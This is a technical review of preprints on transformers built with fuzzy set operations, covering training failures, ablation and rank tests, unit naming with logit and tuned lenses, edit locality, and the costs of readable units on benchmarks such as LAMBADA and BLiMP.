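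The typical variance is about three to five times the threshold, or 0.009 to 0.015. An operand that is 1 at 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance in that range, and so does one that is 0.33 at 10% of tokens and 0 elsewhere. Both count as selective, but only the first clearly marks a feature as present. Even an operand that is 0.12 at 40% of tokens and 0 elsewhere counts as selective. The selective operand that Oskin plots as an illustration has a much higher variance of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

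Oskin also reports that on average about 90% of an operand's values lie near 0 or 1. This figure is steadier than the count, but an operand stuck at 0 or 1 would score 100% on it. The share of values above 0.9, which *Legible-by-Construction* reports for its models, would help distinguish decisive detectors from weak ones.

### Layers that failed to train

In June, Oskin tested how much of the feed-forward budget can go to set operations (the Boolean fraction) before training fails. A full run takes 272,687 steps. After the first 15,000 steps, Oskin stopped any run whose perplexity over a short recent window exceeded 100.

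| Boolean fraction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 25% | Finished |
| 50% | Finished |
| 75% | Stopped near step 136,000 |
| 90% | Stopped near step 24,000 |
| 95% | Stopped near step 32,000 |
| 100% | Stopped near step 16,000 |

Each fraction had only one run, and Oskin attributes the order of the 90% and 95% runs to noise. The model with only set operations stopped almost as soon as the rule took effect, so it may have started failing earlier. Something besides the overall fraction also matters, because a model with set operations in just its first layer failed too, at step 202,000.

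*Legible-by-Construction* gives some reason to doubt the stopping rule. In runs that finished normally, 1% to 2% of the windows exceeded 100, with peaks near 6,000, while the running average stayed flat. The rule stopped one attention model at step 261,750 because a single window reached 705, and that model finished after Oskin loosened the rule. Oskin now treats a rising running average as the sign of true divergence.

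In the June run at 75%, the window perplexity jumped from 51 to 305 while the running average rose only from 92 to 94, so the run does not clearly meet the newer criterion. The run may still have been failing, since its perplexity had been about 38 at step 123,000. The June models also had no crispness pressure, which Oskin considers one source of the harmless spikes.

Oskin tried two remedies on the model with only set operations. Adding a parallel linear path, which lets gradients bypass the sigmoids, delayed the failure from step 16,500 to step 69,000. Rescaling the layer's output to a fixed size delayed it only to step 19,000, so Oskin doubts that large outputs are the cause and suspects saturated gradients. During training, the weights in A's read rows grew two- to fourfold, and about half of the operand values ended up near 0 or 1. Oskin calls this explanation unverified, and it is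 also incomplete, since weak gradients would normally stall training rather than make the error jump.

The clearest divergence occurred in attention. A model with nine membership heads and three ordinary heads per layer failed, although models with six or twelve membership heads trained. Its running average rose from about 85 to 230. In layers 2 to 4, between 68% and 99% of the bounded channels were saturated, and in two of those layers the ordinary heads added vectors more than 100 times as large as those from the bounded heads. Oskin attributes this to too few ordinary heads having to represent everything the bounded heads could not, with their growing outputs saturating the bounded heads further. The measurements come from about 14,000 steps after the trouble began, so they cannot establish whether the saturation or the growth in outputs came first.

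### What "fully Boolean" means

Oskin calls the model in which the crispness penalty caused the collapse "fully Boolean". The term most likely refers to attention, with set operations taking up no more than half of each feed-forward layer. The appendices of the July preprint on training do not define it, but according to one, every attention value has the Boolean form. Another repeats the June limit of about half for feed-forward layers, and according to that appendix the new pressures operate below it. The June results also suggest that a model whose feed-forward layers contained only set operations would have failed long before the end of training.

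The preprint reports 18,432 feed-forward operands in the gated model, or 1,536 per layer. A half-Boolean layer has 1,536 operands, but a layer with only set operations has 1,536 pairs of operands, so the count is not enough to tell which kind of layer the model uses.

The distinction affects how much of the network the percentages describe. If half of each feed-forward layer consists of GELU units, a figure of 25% selective operands amounts to about an eighth of the layer.

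Feed-forward layers with only set operations can be trained under some conditions. In *Legible-by-Construction*, one such model diverged under both pressures but finished training under crispness alone, and all eight September runs without GELU units succeeded. The June limit therefore seems to depend on how Oskin trained those models as well as on the set operations.

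## Testing whether a unit's logical name holds

Training can make two operands crisp and responsive to the text, but the unit that combines them can still have a misleading name. "Quotation but not heading" would be wrong for a unit that ignores headings. Even if the name fits, the unit may not affect the model's predictions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that a network may not use the information researchers can decode from it, and that proving a component matters doesn't reveal what it does.

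A sensible order is therefore to check first whether the unit uses both operands, and then whether the model depends on the unit. The remaining checks are whether a person can name the unit and whether editing it has the effects its name implies.

### Does the unit use both operands?

In the June preprint, Oskin took the tokens at which A is active and measured how much B discriminates among them. A score near 0 means B barely discriminates among these tokens, so the unit is a plain gate on A. In layer 0, the first of twelve, 257 of 384 pairs were active.

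| Discrimination score for B | Pairs in layer 0 | Pairs in layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 221 | 5 |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

B made almost no difference in 221 of the 257 pairs, or 86%. Oskin also searched for strict two-operand units, in which A is active at few tokens and B is high at some of those tokens and low at others. Fewer than ten of the model's 4,608 pairs qualified, nearly all in layer 0. The evidence about deeper layers is limited because layer 6 had only five active pairs to test.

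Oskin also uses the average of AB as a sign of two-operand logic, and concludes from it that only layer 0 has much of this logic. The next table adds a column for the product of the average of A and the average of B.

| Layer | Average A | Average B | Average A × average B | Average AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.484 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.504 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.501 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
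| 4 | 0.076 | 0.504 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 0.506 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.051 | 0.503 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.508 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 11 | 0.067 | 0.506 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The last two columns never differ by more than 0.004, so the average of AB adds almost nothing to the separate averages of A and B. The same average can also result from different behavior. Suppose A is 1 at 20% of tokens and 0 elsewhere. If B is 0.5 everywhere, AB averages 0.10 and the unit is a plain gate. If B is 1 at half of the tokens where A is 1 and 0 at the other half, AB also averages 0.10, but the unit divides A's tokens into two groups. The average of AB is about eight times higher in layer 0 than in layer 1, mainly because A is about nine times more active there. These averages also cover many pairs, so pairs in which B tends to be high when A is high could cancel out pairs in which B tends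 to be low when A is high.

A pair also fails if B is a copy of A, because "A and B" is then just "A and A". Oskin tested for this in the three quantifier models by comparing the correlation between A and B with correlations between operands from different pairs. Only 1% to 3% of pairs were copies. In 51% to 55%, both operands varied and B was not a copy. Oskin acknowledges that this condition is weak, because a B that varies only slightly around 0.5 can meet it.

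### Fading in language, emergence in parity

Oskin argues that a network keeps the logic its task rewards, because two-operand structure faded in the language model but appeared suddenly when small networks learned parity. The evidence for fading is a drop in layer 0's average of AB, but that average mostly reflects how active A is. If B's average stayed near 0.48, a fall in A's average from about 0.40 to 0.18 would explain the whole drop without any loss of logic.

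The parity evidence is better because it measures the share of units that use both operands, which rose from 0.6% to 47.5% as accuracy jumped. The preprint describes the parity and language model results as coming from the same probe, but the language model result is an average of AB. That average can fall while the share of two-operand units rises, if A becomes active at fewer tokens while B starts to divide them. Counting two-operand units at each checkpoint of the language model would make the comparison fair.

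The same problem affects the claim that quantifiers preserve the logic and move it into deeper layers. In the model with learned decay and a gate, the average of AB fell from 0.059 to 0.037 in layer 0 during the first pass, and rose from 0.008 to 0.014 in layer 8. Oskin interprets the rise as genuine logic spreading through the network. Yet the model without quantifiers had a higher layer 8 average (0.025), and Oskin describes that model's deeper units as having degenerated into single-operand gates.

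### Does the model depend on it?

Removing the function-word unit or flipping its B operand hardly changed the model's error, but removing whole blocks had large effects. The table gives the increase in error, in nats.

| Outputs removed | At step 50,000 | At step 100,000 | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All set operations | 3.20 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| As many random GELU units | 1.11 | 1.62 | 4.63 |
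| Set operations in layer 0 only | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.23 |

An increase of 2.23 nats multiplies perplexity by about nine. Oskin concludes that layer 0 is irreplaceable and links this to the layer's two-operand logic. However, removing the block removes A along with B, and most of the active pairs in that layer are plain gates on A. A test of the logic would keep A and fix each B at its average value. The control removes GELU units from every layer, so we also don't know how much damage removing the same number from layer 0 alone would have caused.

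At every checkpoint, removing the set operations across the whole network had a larger effect than removing the random GELU units, but the difference shrank from 2.09 to 0.53 nats. The effects of removing the set operations one layer at a time add up to only about 3.5 nats, compared with 5.16 nats for removing them all at once. This suggests that layers can partly compensate for one another.

Such compensation makes ablation hard to interpret, because the measured effect depends on how the rest of the system reacts as well as on what the missing part did. In September, Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a GELU model's predictions. The predicted token's score fell by only 42% to 50% of what those components had contributed, because the remaining components responded to the change. Hu and colleagues point to a similar effect in zebra finches. Briefly silencing a brain region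 involved in song disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover.

A unit can also be unnecessary because the model has another way to produce the same prediction. Oskin searched for small sets of components that could produce a prediction with every other component at that position switched off. The median set had eight of the model's 46,080 components. Searches from two different starting points often found different sets for the same prediction, and about a fifth of these pairs had no component in common. A component can therefore be essential to one of these sets even though the model can make the same prediction without it.

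To get around this redundancy, the June preprint removes a direction from a layer's whole output, which erases a distinction from all the units that carry it. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Removing the direction that separates function words from content words did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For the direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228, or 442 after the second pass.

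These ratios probably overstate how much the model relies on the two directions, because a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions usually captures very little of a layer's output. A stricter control would be a direction with as much variation but no known meaning. The location of the damage is more informative. Removing the boundary direction did 4.2 times as much damage at the relevant tokens, and removing the function-word direction did 1.6 times as much. Both results support the claim that the model uses these distinctions, but they don't show that it computes them with an "and" or a "but not", since a GELU layer could supply the same directions.

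### The rank test

In the July model with a learned gate, removing any single intersection had almost no effect, while removing all of them raised the loss by 0.65 nats. Oskin considers two explanations. The layer may contain many copies of a few detectors, or it may spread each concept over many units that differ from one another.

The rank test removes a layer's intersections and adds back a simplified version of their combined output. A rank-1 version uses a single vector, scaled up or down at each token, and a rank-r version combines r such vectors. If a hundred units all detect commas, their outputs rise and fall together, so one vector can reproduce their combined output. If they detect a hundred unrelated features and their output vectors point in different directions, one vector reproduces only a small part of that output.

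| | Layer 0 | Layers 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank needed to restore the effect | 4 (restores 95%) | about 256 |
| Best match between a pattern and a single unit | correlation above 0.9 | correlation of 0.4 to 0.7 |

In layer 0, about 180 units share each pattern, and Oskin concludes that the layer computes the same few operations many times. The high correlations with single units make this conclusion more convincing. The low rank alone would not establish it, because units that detect different things can write in the same direction.

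For layers 9 and 10, the preprint concludes that many units jointly represent each concept. A high rank rules out the possibility that the units are copies of a few detectors, but it would also result if hundreds of units each detected something different. The low correlations don't rule this out, because the patterns in a low-rank approximation can be mixtures of several independent detectors. The test also doesn't distinguish conjunctions from gates. If every B were fixed at 0.5, each intersection would equal half of A, and the block could still have a rank of 4 or 256.

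The most active pattern was often unimportant. At every layer, a single pattern accounted for 74% to 90% of the variation in the units' activations, but restoring the strongest pattern in layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the lost performance. A researcher who chose units by how strongly they vary would therefore choose the wrong ones.

Simple features of the text tended to have their own unit. For each feature, Oskin compared the best single intersection in layer 10 with the best weighted combination of all the intersections in that layer. The scores are AUCs for detecting the feature, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

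| Detector | Newline | Digit | Punctuation | Start of a word | Capitalized word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best intersection | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All intersections combined | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

A combination of all the units could always match the best single unit, so its lower scores for newlines and digits must come from imperfect fitting. Gaps of a few points therefore mean little. A more abstract pattern, which responds to clause and sentence openings such as "But", "If" and "When", involved 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it.

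### Can a person name it?

In the same July model, 78% of the feed-forward operands were selective, meaning they were crisp and varied with the text. Oskin uses this to measure detection, which doesn't require knowing what the operand detects. For naming, Oskin examines what the units write.

The logit lens compares a unit's write column with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the unit would promote if its column reached the output unchanged. The lens decoded 38.7% of the units (7,131 of 18,432) to a nameable category of words.

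The logit lens often fails in the middle layers of a network, because they may represent the same information along different directions from the final layer. Suppose the final layer represents "than" as (1, 0) and "cheese" as (0, 1), while a middle layer represents "than" as (0, 1) and later layers rotate it to (1, 0). The logit lens would decode the middle layer's vector as "cheese". A tuned lens learns a map from each layer's vectors to the final layer's, in this case a quarter turn, and so correctly returns "than". In the middle layers of the July model, a tuned lens raised decoding accuracy from 5–8% to 30–36%.

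When Oskin counted a unit as nameable if either lens gave it a category, the share of nameable units rose from 38.7% to 65.3% overall and from 15% to 73% in one layer. In the last layer, only about 10% of units were nameable. The tuned lens could add little there because almost no rotation remains to be corrected. Oskin attributes the low figure to units that make small adjustments to many tokens.

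Some of the rise could be due to chance, because each unit gets two opportunities to match a category. Running the same test on random columns would show how much. In June, Oskin did compare columns with random ones, and estimated that only about 2% of a quantifier model's parameters, including those in attention, were nameable. The model and measure were different, but the estimate shows how much the answer depends on the criterion.

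A tuned lens can also make a unit appear to do what later layers do, because it learns what a layer's vectors usually turn into. For example, the July model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Oskin reports that the tuned lens reveals this computation about six layers earlier than the logit lens, with a unit in layer 3 already promoting "worst" and one in layer 5 promoting "opposite". But the logit-lens results come only from the final token, whereas the tuned-lens results come from whichever position looked most relevant for each layer. Some of the six-layer gain may therefore come from searching more positions.

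The 78% and 38.7% figures also measure different things. Only the pair's outputs, AB and A(1 − B), have write columns; the operands have none. In principle, an output can have a nameable column even if its operands never vary, so nameable units need not be a subset of selective ones. Oskin treats them as a subset when concluding that the model names only about half of what it detects.

A logical name is mainly a claim about what a unit reads, and lenses applied to write columns don't test that. For example, the licensing detector that promotes "than" barely responds to "than". In September, Oskin introduced a method for naming inputs that requires no training. It places each token in many texts and averages the vectors that a layer receives at that position. Comparing a unit's read row with these averages identified 58.9% of the eight tokens that drive the unit most. Comparing it with the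 vocabulary, as the logit lens does, identified 7%, and chance would give 1.6%. The method became unreliable for tokens further down the list, and about three-quarters of what drove the units had no name in the vocabulary.

The September test used an ordinary GELU model, so reading a unit's inputs in this way doesn't require set operations. Oskin could also name the outputs of close to half of that model's components from the predictions they contributed to most. These names include a quantity, such as "supplies a seventh of the push towards 'dogs'", so they can be checked by ablation. Removing components credited with less than 5% of the push lowered the token's logit (the model's raw score for it) by about a third of a point, while removing those credited with more than 15% lowered it by over two points. The correlation between the credited share and the drop in the logit was 0.60.

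### The "king and France" unit

One can test a unit's logical name by editing one operand and checking whether the output responds as the formula implies. Oskin demonstrates this with a single unit in layer 6 of the July model. Oskin subtracts the average input vector in texts without the word "king" from the average in texts with it, and bases A's read row on the result. B gets a direction for "France" in the same way, and the unit's formula stays the same.

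On texts not used to find the directions, A responded only when "king" was present and B only when "France" was. Their intersection peaked at 0.35 when both were present, which is roughly what two memberships of about 0.6 give when multiplied together. Oskin reports exactly 0 in the other three cases, which must involve rounding or a threshold, because a product of sigmoids never reaches 0. The peak is modest because the feed-forward layer can combine the two concepts only if attention has brought strong signals for both to the same token.

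A GELU unit can require two inputs at once if it has a suitable threshold, as McCulloch and Pitts showed for simpler neurons. Oskin claims it cannot, because it adds its inputs. Suppose "king" and "France" each add 3 to the sum and a constant subtracts 4. With both present, the sum is 2 and GELU returns 1.95. With only one present, the sum is −1 and GELU returns −0.16. The GELU model has no bias terms to supply the constant, but in September Oskin built such a constant from the geometry of the layer when an installed unit needed to be off by default.

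The set-operation unit still has an advantage, because a strong signal for one concept can't make up for the absence of the other. An unusually strong "king" signal that adds 6 would bring the GELU unit's sum to 2 even if the text never mentions France. In the set-operation unit's product, A can't exceed 1, so the output stays low as long as B is near 0.

### Do edits stay local?

Oskin also compared set-operation units with GELU units as places to make an edit. Each edit adds a multiple of a chosen token's vector to a unit's write column, so that the model promotes that token whenever the unit fires. Oskin scaled the edits to have equal effects where the units fire, then measured the side effects where they don't, using KL divergence, which is 0 if an edit leaves the model's predictions unchanged and grows as they shift.

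The side effects were 184 times smaller for set-operation units than for GELU units in layers 6 to 8, and 52 times smaller in layers 9 to 11. Oskin found no clear advantage in the first six layers, three of which (1, 2 and 4) had no set-operation outputs that fired strongly enough to edit.

Much of this advantage follows from how the edit is computed. It adds the token's vector multiplied by the unit's value, so if that value is almost 0 when the unit is off, the edit has almost no effect there. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so an off value about 14 times closer to 0 would be enough to make the side effects 184 times smaller. When Oskin counted every position, including those where the units fire, the total change was 0.019 for set-operation units and 0.026 for GELU units.

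Among 294 set-operation units, crisper ones had smaller side effects, with a rank correlation of −0.56. Depth may explain part of this, because most of the crisp units were in deep layers and most of the others were in shallow ones. Units with nameable write columns had, if anything, larger side effects, with a correlation of 0.48. Local edits are therefore not evidence that a unit's name is right. The test depends only on where the unit fires, so a unit wrongly named "quotation but not heading" could pass as easily as a correctly named one.

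Promoting a word also differs from making the model behave as if the text had mentioned it. Oskin compared the model's predictions with and without edits to those it makes after a real mention of France. The KL divergence was 0.77 without an edit. Adding a difference-of-means direction for "France" reduced it to 0.45 and made related words such as "Paris" more likely. Adding the token's own vector in a late layer raised it to between 13 and 30, because the model mostly promoted the word "France" itself. The two edits seem to differ in layer as well as direction, so the gap may not be due to direction alone.

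### Installed and learned conjunctions

The "king and France" unit shows that the formula works inside a trained model, and that the vectors reaching layer 6 carry separate signals for the two words. It provides very little evidence about the conjunctions that training produced. Oskin chose both operands and overwrote whatever the unit had learned, so the edit could have succeeded even if every learned pair were a plain gate. Oskin also reported the unit's own value, so an effect on the model's next word would need a separate test.

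Learned pairs are harder to test because nobody knows in advance what A and B should mean. Oskin suggests that many of their outputs combine the model's internal concepts, which may have no names in any human language.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and deriving predictions that would fail if it performed a different one. For a learned unit named "quotation but not heading", where A represents quotation and B represents heading, turning a quotation into a heading should lower the unit's output while A stays high. The output of a plain gate on A would not change. Fixing B at its average should worsen the model's predictions mainly at quotations, where the distinction matters.

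The closest experiment to this test on a learned unit was in June, when flipping B in the function-word unit had almost no effect. B may do nothing, or other units may substitute for it, since many carry the same distinction. Flipping or fixing B in all of those units at once could show which explanation is right.

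## Weighing readability against performance

An accurate name for a unit is less useful if the model predicts badly. Designers of fuzzy systems had to weigh readability against accuracy long before anyone put set operations in a transformer, and researchers still study how to balance the two.

### The trade-off in fuzzy modelling

A fuzzy system is easiest to read when it has a few rules about broad sets. The fan controller described earlier has two rules that anyone can check. To match the ideal fan speed more closely, a designer could divide "warm" into "slightly warm", "warm" and "very warm", and write a rule for each combination of temperature and humidity sets. The system would then take longer to read, and few people could say where "slightly warm" ends. With three sets per input, there are 9 possible rules for two inputs and 59,049 for ten. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*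 (2025) describes a rule base with hundreds of rules as "essentially a black box".

Many researchers have treated the trade-off between readability and performance as an optimization problem with two goals. *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems* (2019) reviews algorithms that search for systems for which no other system is both more accurate and simpler. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) continues this line of work. Such algorithms often measure readability by counting rules and membership functions, but this doesn't measure whether a membership function labeled "warm" still matches the meaning of the word after training.

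Which classifier is simpler can also depend on whether one counts only the rules or also the conditions inside them. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) compares gradient descent with a genetic algorithm for training fuzzy rules on 40 datasets. Gradient descent gave significantly higher accuracy. It produced more rules, but its classifiers were simpler when the conditions were counted too. The genetic algorithm did best with its smaller models, so extra rules help only if the training method can use them.

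In *Fuzzy Neural Network Performance and Interpretability of Quantum Wavefunction Probability Predictions*, Zanineli, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off on a small physics problem, predicting how likely an electron is to be at each point around the two protons of a hydrogen molecular ion. Their ordinary network had 2,305 parameters, and their versions of ANFIS, the neuro-fuzzy system behind the fan example, had 39 or 45. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

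| Grid size | Ordinary network | ANFIS, Gaussian sets | ANFIS, bell-shaped sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.958 |
| 400 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

At a grid size of 200, the average error of the Gaussian version was more than four times that of the ordinary network, but its fuzzy sets had a physical meaning. They were centred about 1.2 ångströms to either side of the middle, close to the protons, so a condition can be read as "the electron is near this proton". However, the errors were largest at the peaks of the distribution. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of readability from that of size, because Zanineli and colleagues did not report results for an ordinary network with 45 parameters, which might have done no better than ANFIS.

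### Rule networks on tabular data

Perreault and colleagues compared their rule network with two stronger competitors. RRL (Rule-based Representation Learner) has similar AND and OR units, but its last layer adds up weighted rules, so no single rule determines the answer. XGBoost combines many decision trees and is not meant to be readable. F1 is 100 when a classifier finds every case of a class and raises no false alarms.

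| Dataset | F1, rule network | F1, RRL | F1, XGBoost | Rules, rule network | Rules, RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 8 | 314 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 7 | 35 |
| Wine | 94.4 | 95.6 | 98.2 | 29 | 39 |
| Monk's second problem | 79.2 | 95.3 | 87.9 | 19 | 101 |
| Balance scale | 53.8 | 78.8 | 66.9 | 72 | 169 |
| Adult (income) | 65.4 | 80.3 | 70.5 | 69 | 2,855 |

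Readability did not reduce performance on tic-tac-toe and reduced it very little on kidney disease. The 16-point loss on Monk's second problem comes from training, which Perreault and colleagues say suffers from vanishing gradients. Fifteen rules with six conditions each describe that problem exactly, and the network could have represented all of them, but it learned about half. RRL reached 95.3 without learning any of the 15 rules.

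The balance scale is a different case. It tips towards the side with the larger product of weight and distance, and a list of AND and OR rules can express this only by going through all 625 cases. The list is long because the formula is restricted to AND and OR, so better training wouldn't shorten it. A formula that compared the two products would also be readable, and it would be shorter.

Comparing rule counts understates the rule network's complexity, because its rules are longer. Multiplying the number of rules by their average size gives about 160 conditions for the rule network on the wine data and about 40 for RRL. On the income data the order reverses, with about 1,600 for the rule network and 11,500 for RRL. The income scores need some caution, because RRL beats XGBoost by a surprising ten points, which could come from a difference in how the F1 scores average over the two classes.

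Short rules can also overfit the training data. On a dataset of network attacks, the rule network needed 24 rules and scored 99.7 on the training data, while an established method called Logical Analysis of Data needed 37 rules and scored 95.9. On test data with 16 new types of attack, the rule network scored 81.4 and Logical Analysis of Data scored 84.8.

### What set operations cost a language model

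In June, Oskin compared the NC-FFN, which uses a quarter of each feed-forward layer for set operations, with a GELU model of the same size.

| Measure | GELU, first pass | NC-FFN, first pass | GELU, second pass | NC-FFN, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.00 | 19.11 | 18.32 | 18.36 |
| BLiMP | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.823 | 0.790 |

The tie on perplexity is convincing. Oskin's five healthy GELU runs in September ranged from 19.00 to 19.65, so 19.11 would have been a good result for an ordinary model.

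The evidence on grammar is less clear. The BLiMP gap widened from 0.019 to 0.033 because the GELU model kept improving and the NC-FFN barely improved. Oskin calls this deficit robust, but the error estimate behind that judgement covers only the choice of test sentences, not the variation between training runs. The GELU model did better on 36 of the 67 subtasks and worse on 22, with nine ties. If the models were equally good and the subtasks independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about 9% of the time.

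The largest loss, 0.31, was on a subtask about sentences like "Whose book did you read?" and the ungrammatical "Whose did you read book?". The NC-FFN also lost 0.18 and 0.14 on two tests of words such as "ever", which usually need a negative word or a question, though it gained 0.23 on another. As Oskin points out, a built-in "not" evidently doesn't help a model with negation in grammar.

### The capacity argument

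As mentioned earlier, Oskin attributes the grammar deficit to operand pairs providing fewer separate features than GELU units. The argument starts from the fact that a pair's outputs add up to A:

AB + A(1 − B) = A

If the outputs have write columns c₁ and c₂, substituting A − AB for A(1 − B) turns the pair's contribution into

A·c₂ + AB·(c₁ − c₂)

Whatever columns training produces, the pair can therefore write only the free-standing feature A and the product AB, not B on its own. Two GELU units use the same number of weights and provide two free-standing features, and this difference adds up over a whole layer.

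| Boolean fraction | Free-standing features | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,072 | 0 |
| 25% | 2,688 | 384 |
| 50% | 2,304 | 768 |
| 100% | 1,536 | 1,536 |

If predicting ordinary text mostly benefits from free-standing features, the NC-FFN in effect has a narrower layer. This follows from the algebra, but it is uncertain whether it explains the grammar gap. A shortage of features should also hurt perplexity, yet the perplexity gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.04 while the grammar gap grew. Oskin attributes the shrinking perplexity gap to the deeper pairs becoming something like ordinary units, but a pair that acts as a plain gate still uses two units' weights for one feature.

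A GELU model with 2,688 units per layer would test the argument. If it matched the full baseline on BLiMP, the missing features could not explain the deficit.

### How far "parity" stretches

At a Boolean fraction of 50%, perplexity rose to 21.6, against 19.0 for the baseline. Oskin calls this increase small. For comparison, a second pass through the training data lowered the baseline's perplexity by 0.7, about a quarter of that increase. However, one of the three GELU runs that went wrong in September also ended at 21.6, so the single run at 50% may have gone wrong too.

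The July preprints describe their more readable models as at parity with an ordinary model. *Legible-by-Construction* uses that description for LAMBADA accuracies from 0.22 to 0.27 and BLiMP scores within 0.03 of the baseline. All five healthy GELU runs scored at least 0.248 on LAMBADA, so 0.22 is below the normal range. This definition of parity would also include a BLiMP gap of 0.019, which counted as a robust deficit in June.

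The preprint also reports scores on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. All 27 bounded models in its one-pass comparisons scored between 0.371 and 0.407, below the baseline's 0.412. Oskin treats these differences as noise from single runs. But noise in the 27 runs would be unlikely to put all of them below the baseline, so either the design lowers scores or the single baseline run scored high by chance. Scoring a few more runs of the GELU baseline would show which.

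The models with the most readable operands come from the July preprint on training. The variance floor in the table is the penalty that stops operands from becoming constant, and the learned gate mixes each set operation with a GELU.

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| GELU baseline | 109 | 0.807 |
| With a variance floor | 144 | 0.819 |
| With a learned gate | 143 | 0.809 |

The figure of 109 comes from the June preprint, and *Legible-by-Construction* also uses it as its baseline. The preprints describe the same setup for the GELU models, with 12 layers, 768 numbers per token, about 125 million parameters and one pass through web text. The comparison is therefore reasonable, though the runs were not planned as a single experiment.

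On this evidence, the gated model matches the baseline on grammar but not on LAMBADA, where its perplexity is about 31% higher. Its LAMBADA accuracy of 0.232 is lower than in any healthy GELU run. With the variance floor, overall perplexity was 20.1, which is also outside the normal range. The penalties on the feed-forward operands probably don't cause the LAMBADA gap, because Oskin reports a LAMBADA perplexity of 153 for the same design without them. The BLiMP scores also weaken the capacity argument, since these models give up free-standing features and still match the baseline on grammar.

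A second pass through the data makes the cost easier to see.

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity, first pass | Second pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU baseline | 109.4 | 78.1 | −31.3 |
| NC-FFN | 102.4 | 85.5 | −16.9 |
| Quantifiers that never forget | 110.9 | 94.0 | −16.9 |
| Quantifiers with learned decay | 110.3 | 87.6 | −22.7 |
| Learned decay and a gate | 94.6 | 96.3 | +1.7 |
| Boolean attention, 25% set operations | 115.7 | 98.2 | −17.5 |
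| Boolean attention, 50% set operations | 109.9 | 94.6 | −15.3 |

All six readable models gained less from the second pass than the baseline did, including the two that had been clearly ahead of it. Parity after one pass may therefore understate how much performance readable units lose in models that train for longer. But all six comparisons use the same baseline, so chance variation in its second pass could produce the whole pattern.

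There is also a trade-off among the readable models. Of the models in *Legible-by-Construction* that combine Boolean attention with set operations, the one trained with both sparsity and crispness penalties scored best, with 0.266 on LAMBADA and 0.816 on BLiMP. But only 1.9% of its feed-forward operand values were above 0.9, which leaves little activity to name. The model trained with the crispness penalty alone had 17.5% of values above 0.9 and scored 0.261 on LAMBADA and 0.798 on BLiMP. The LAMBADA difference is too small to be meaningful.

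### Fewer readers, longer descriptions

Another July experiment changed how units share information. An ordinary network tends to compute a useful feature once and use it in many later units. For example, a "royalty" feature could be used for both "king" and "queen". This avoids repeated computation, but editing the feature affects every unit that uses it.

Oskin discouraged such sharing by adding a penalty equal to the average squared correlation over all pairs of operands in a layer. Units that depend on the same feature tend to be active together, so the easiest way to lower the penalty is to stop sharing.

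| Strength of penalty | Average correlation | Inputs needed to describe a unit | Units that read each concept | Selective operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 2.2 | 20.8 | 79% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 71% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 14.9 | 1.4 | 62% |

At full strength, each concept had 1.4 readers instead of about 21. Editing a concept meant changing one unit, rather than the group of typically 562 units that fire together in the original model. However, each unit needed a longer description. Oskin measured this by rebuilding a unit's input from as few known parts as possible, such as tokens, earlier concepts and attention outputs. The original units needed about two parts and the new ones about 15. For example, one new unit that responds to expressions of degree, such as "how much" and "how far", combines evidence from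 about 15 separate sources.

The weakest penalty does not fit a simple trade-off, because it cut the number of readers by almost two-thirds and also shortened the descriptions. Its only visible drawback was that selective operands fell from 79% to 71%. Oskin mentions this as a minor complication, but the weakest penalty may be the best of the five settings for someone who wants both short descriptions and local edits.

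The penalty did not hurt prediction. At full strength, LAMBADA perplexity was 133 and accuracy was 0.239, compared with 143 and 0.232 without the penalty. But a model whose concepts share nothing might struggle to combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways, since "king" and "queen" would no longer overlap. Oskin raises this possibility but has not tested it. LAMBADA and the perplexity measure use ordinary text, which may rarely require such combinations.

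### Explaining one prediction

The same experiment shows most clearly how readability can help. Each component of a transformer adds a vector to a running total, and the score of the next word depends on that total, so the score can be divided among the components. Oskin did this for the earlier prediction of "than" after "The cat is much bigger".

| Model | Effective number of contributors |
|---|---|
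| GELU | about 1,200 |
| Set operations with a learned gate | about 31 |
| The same, with decorrelation | about 15 |

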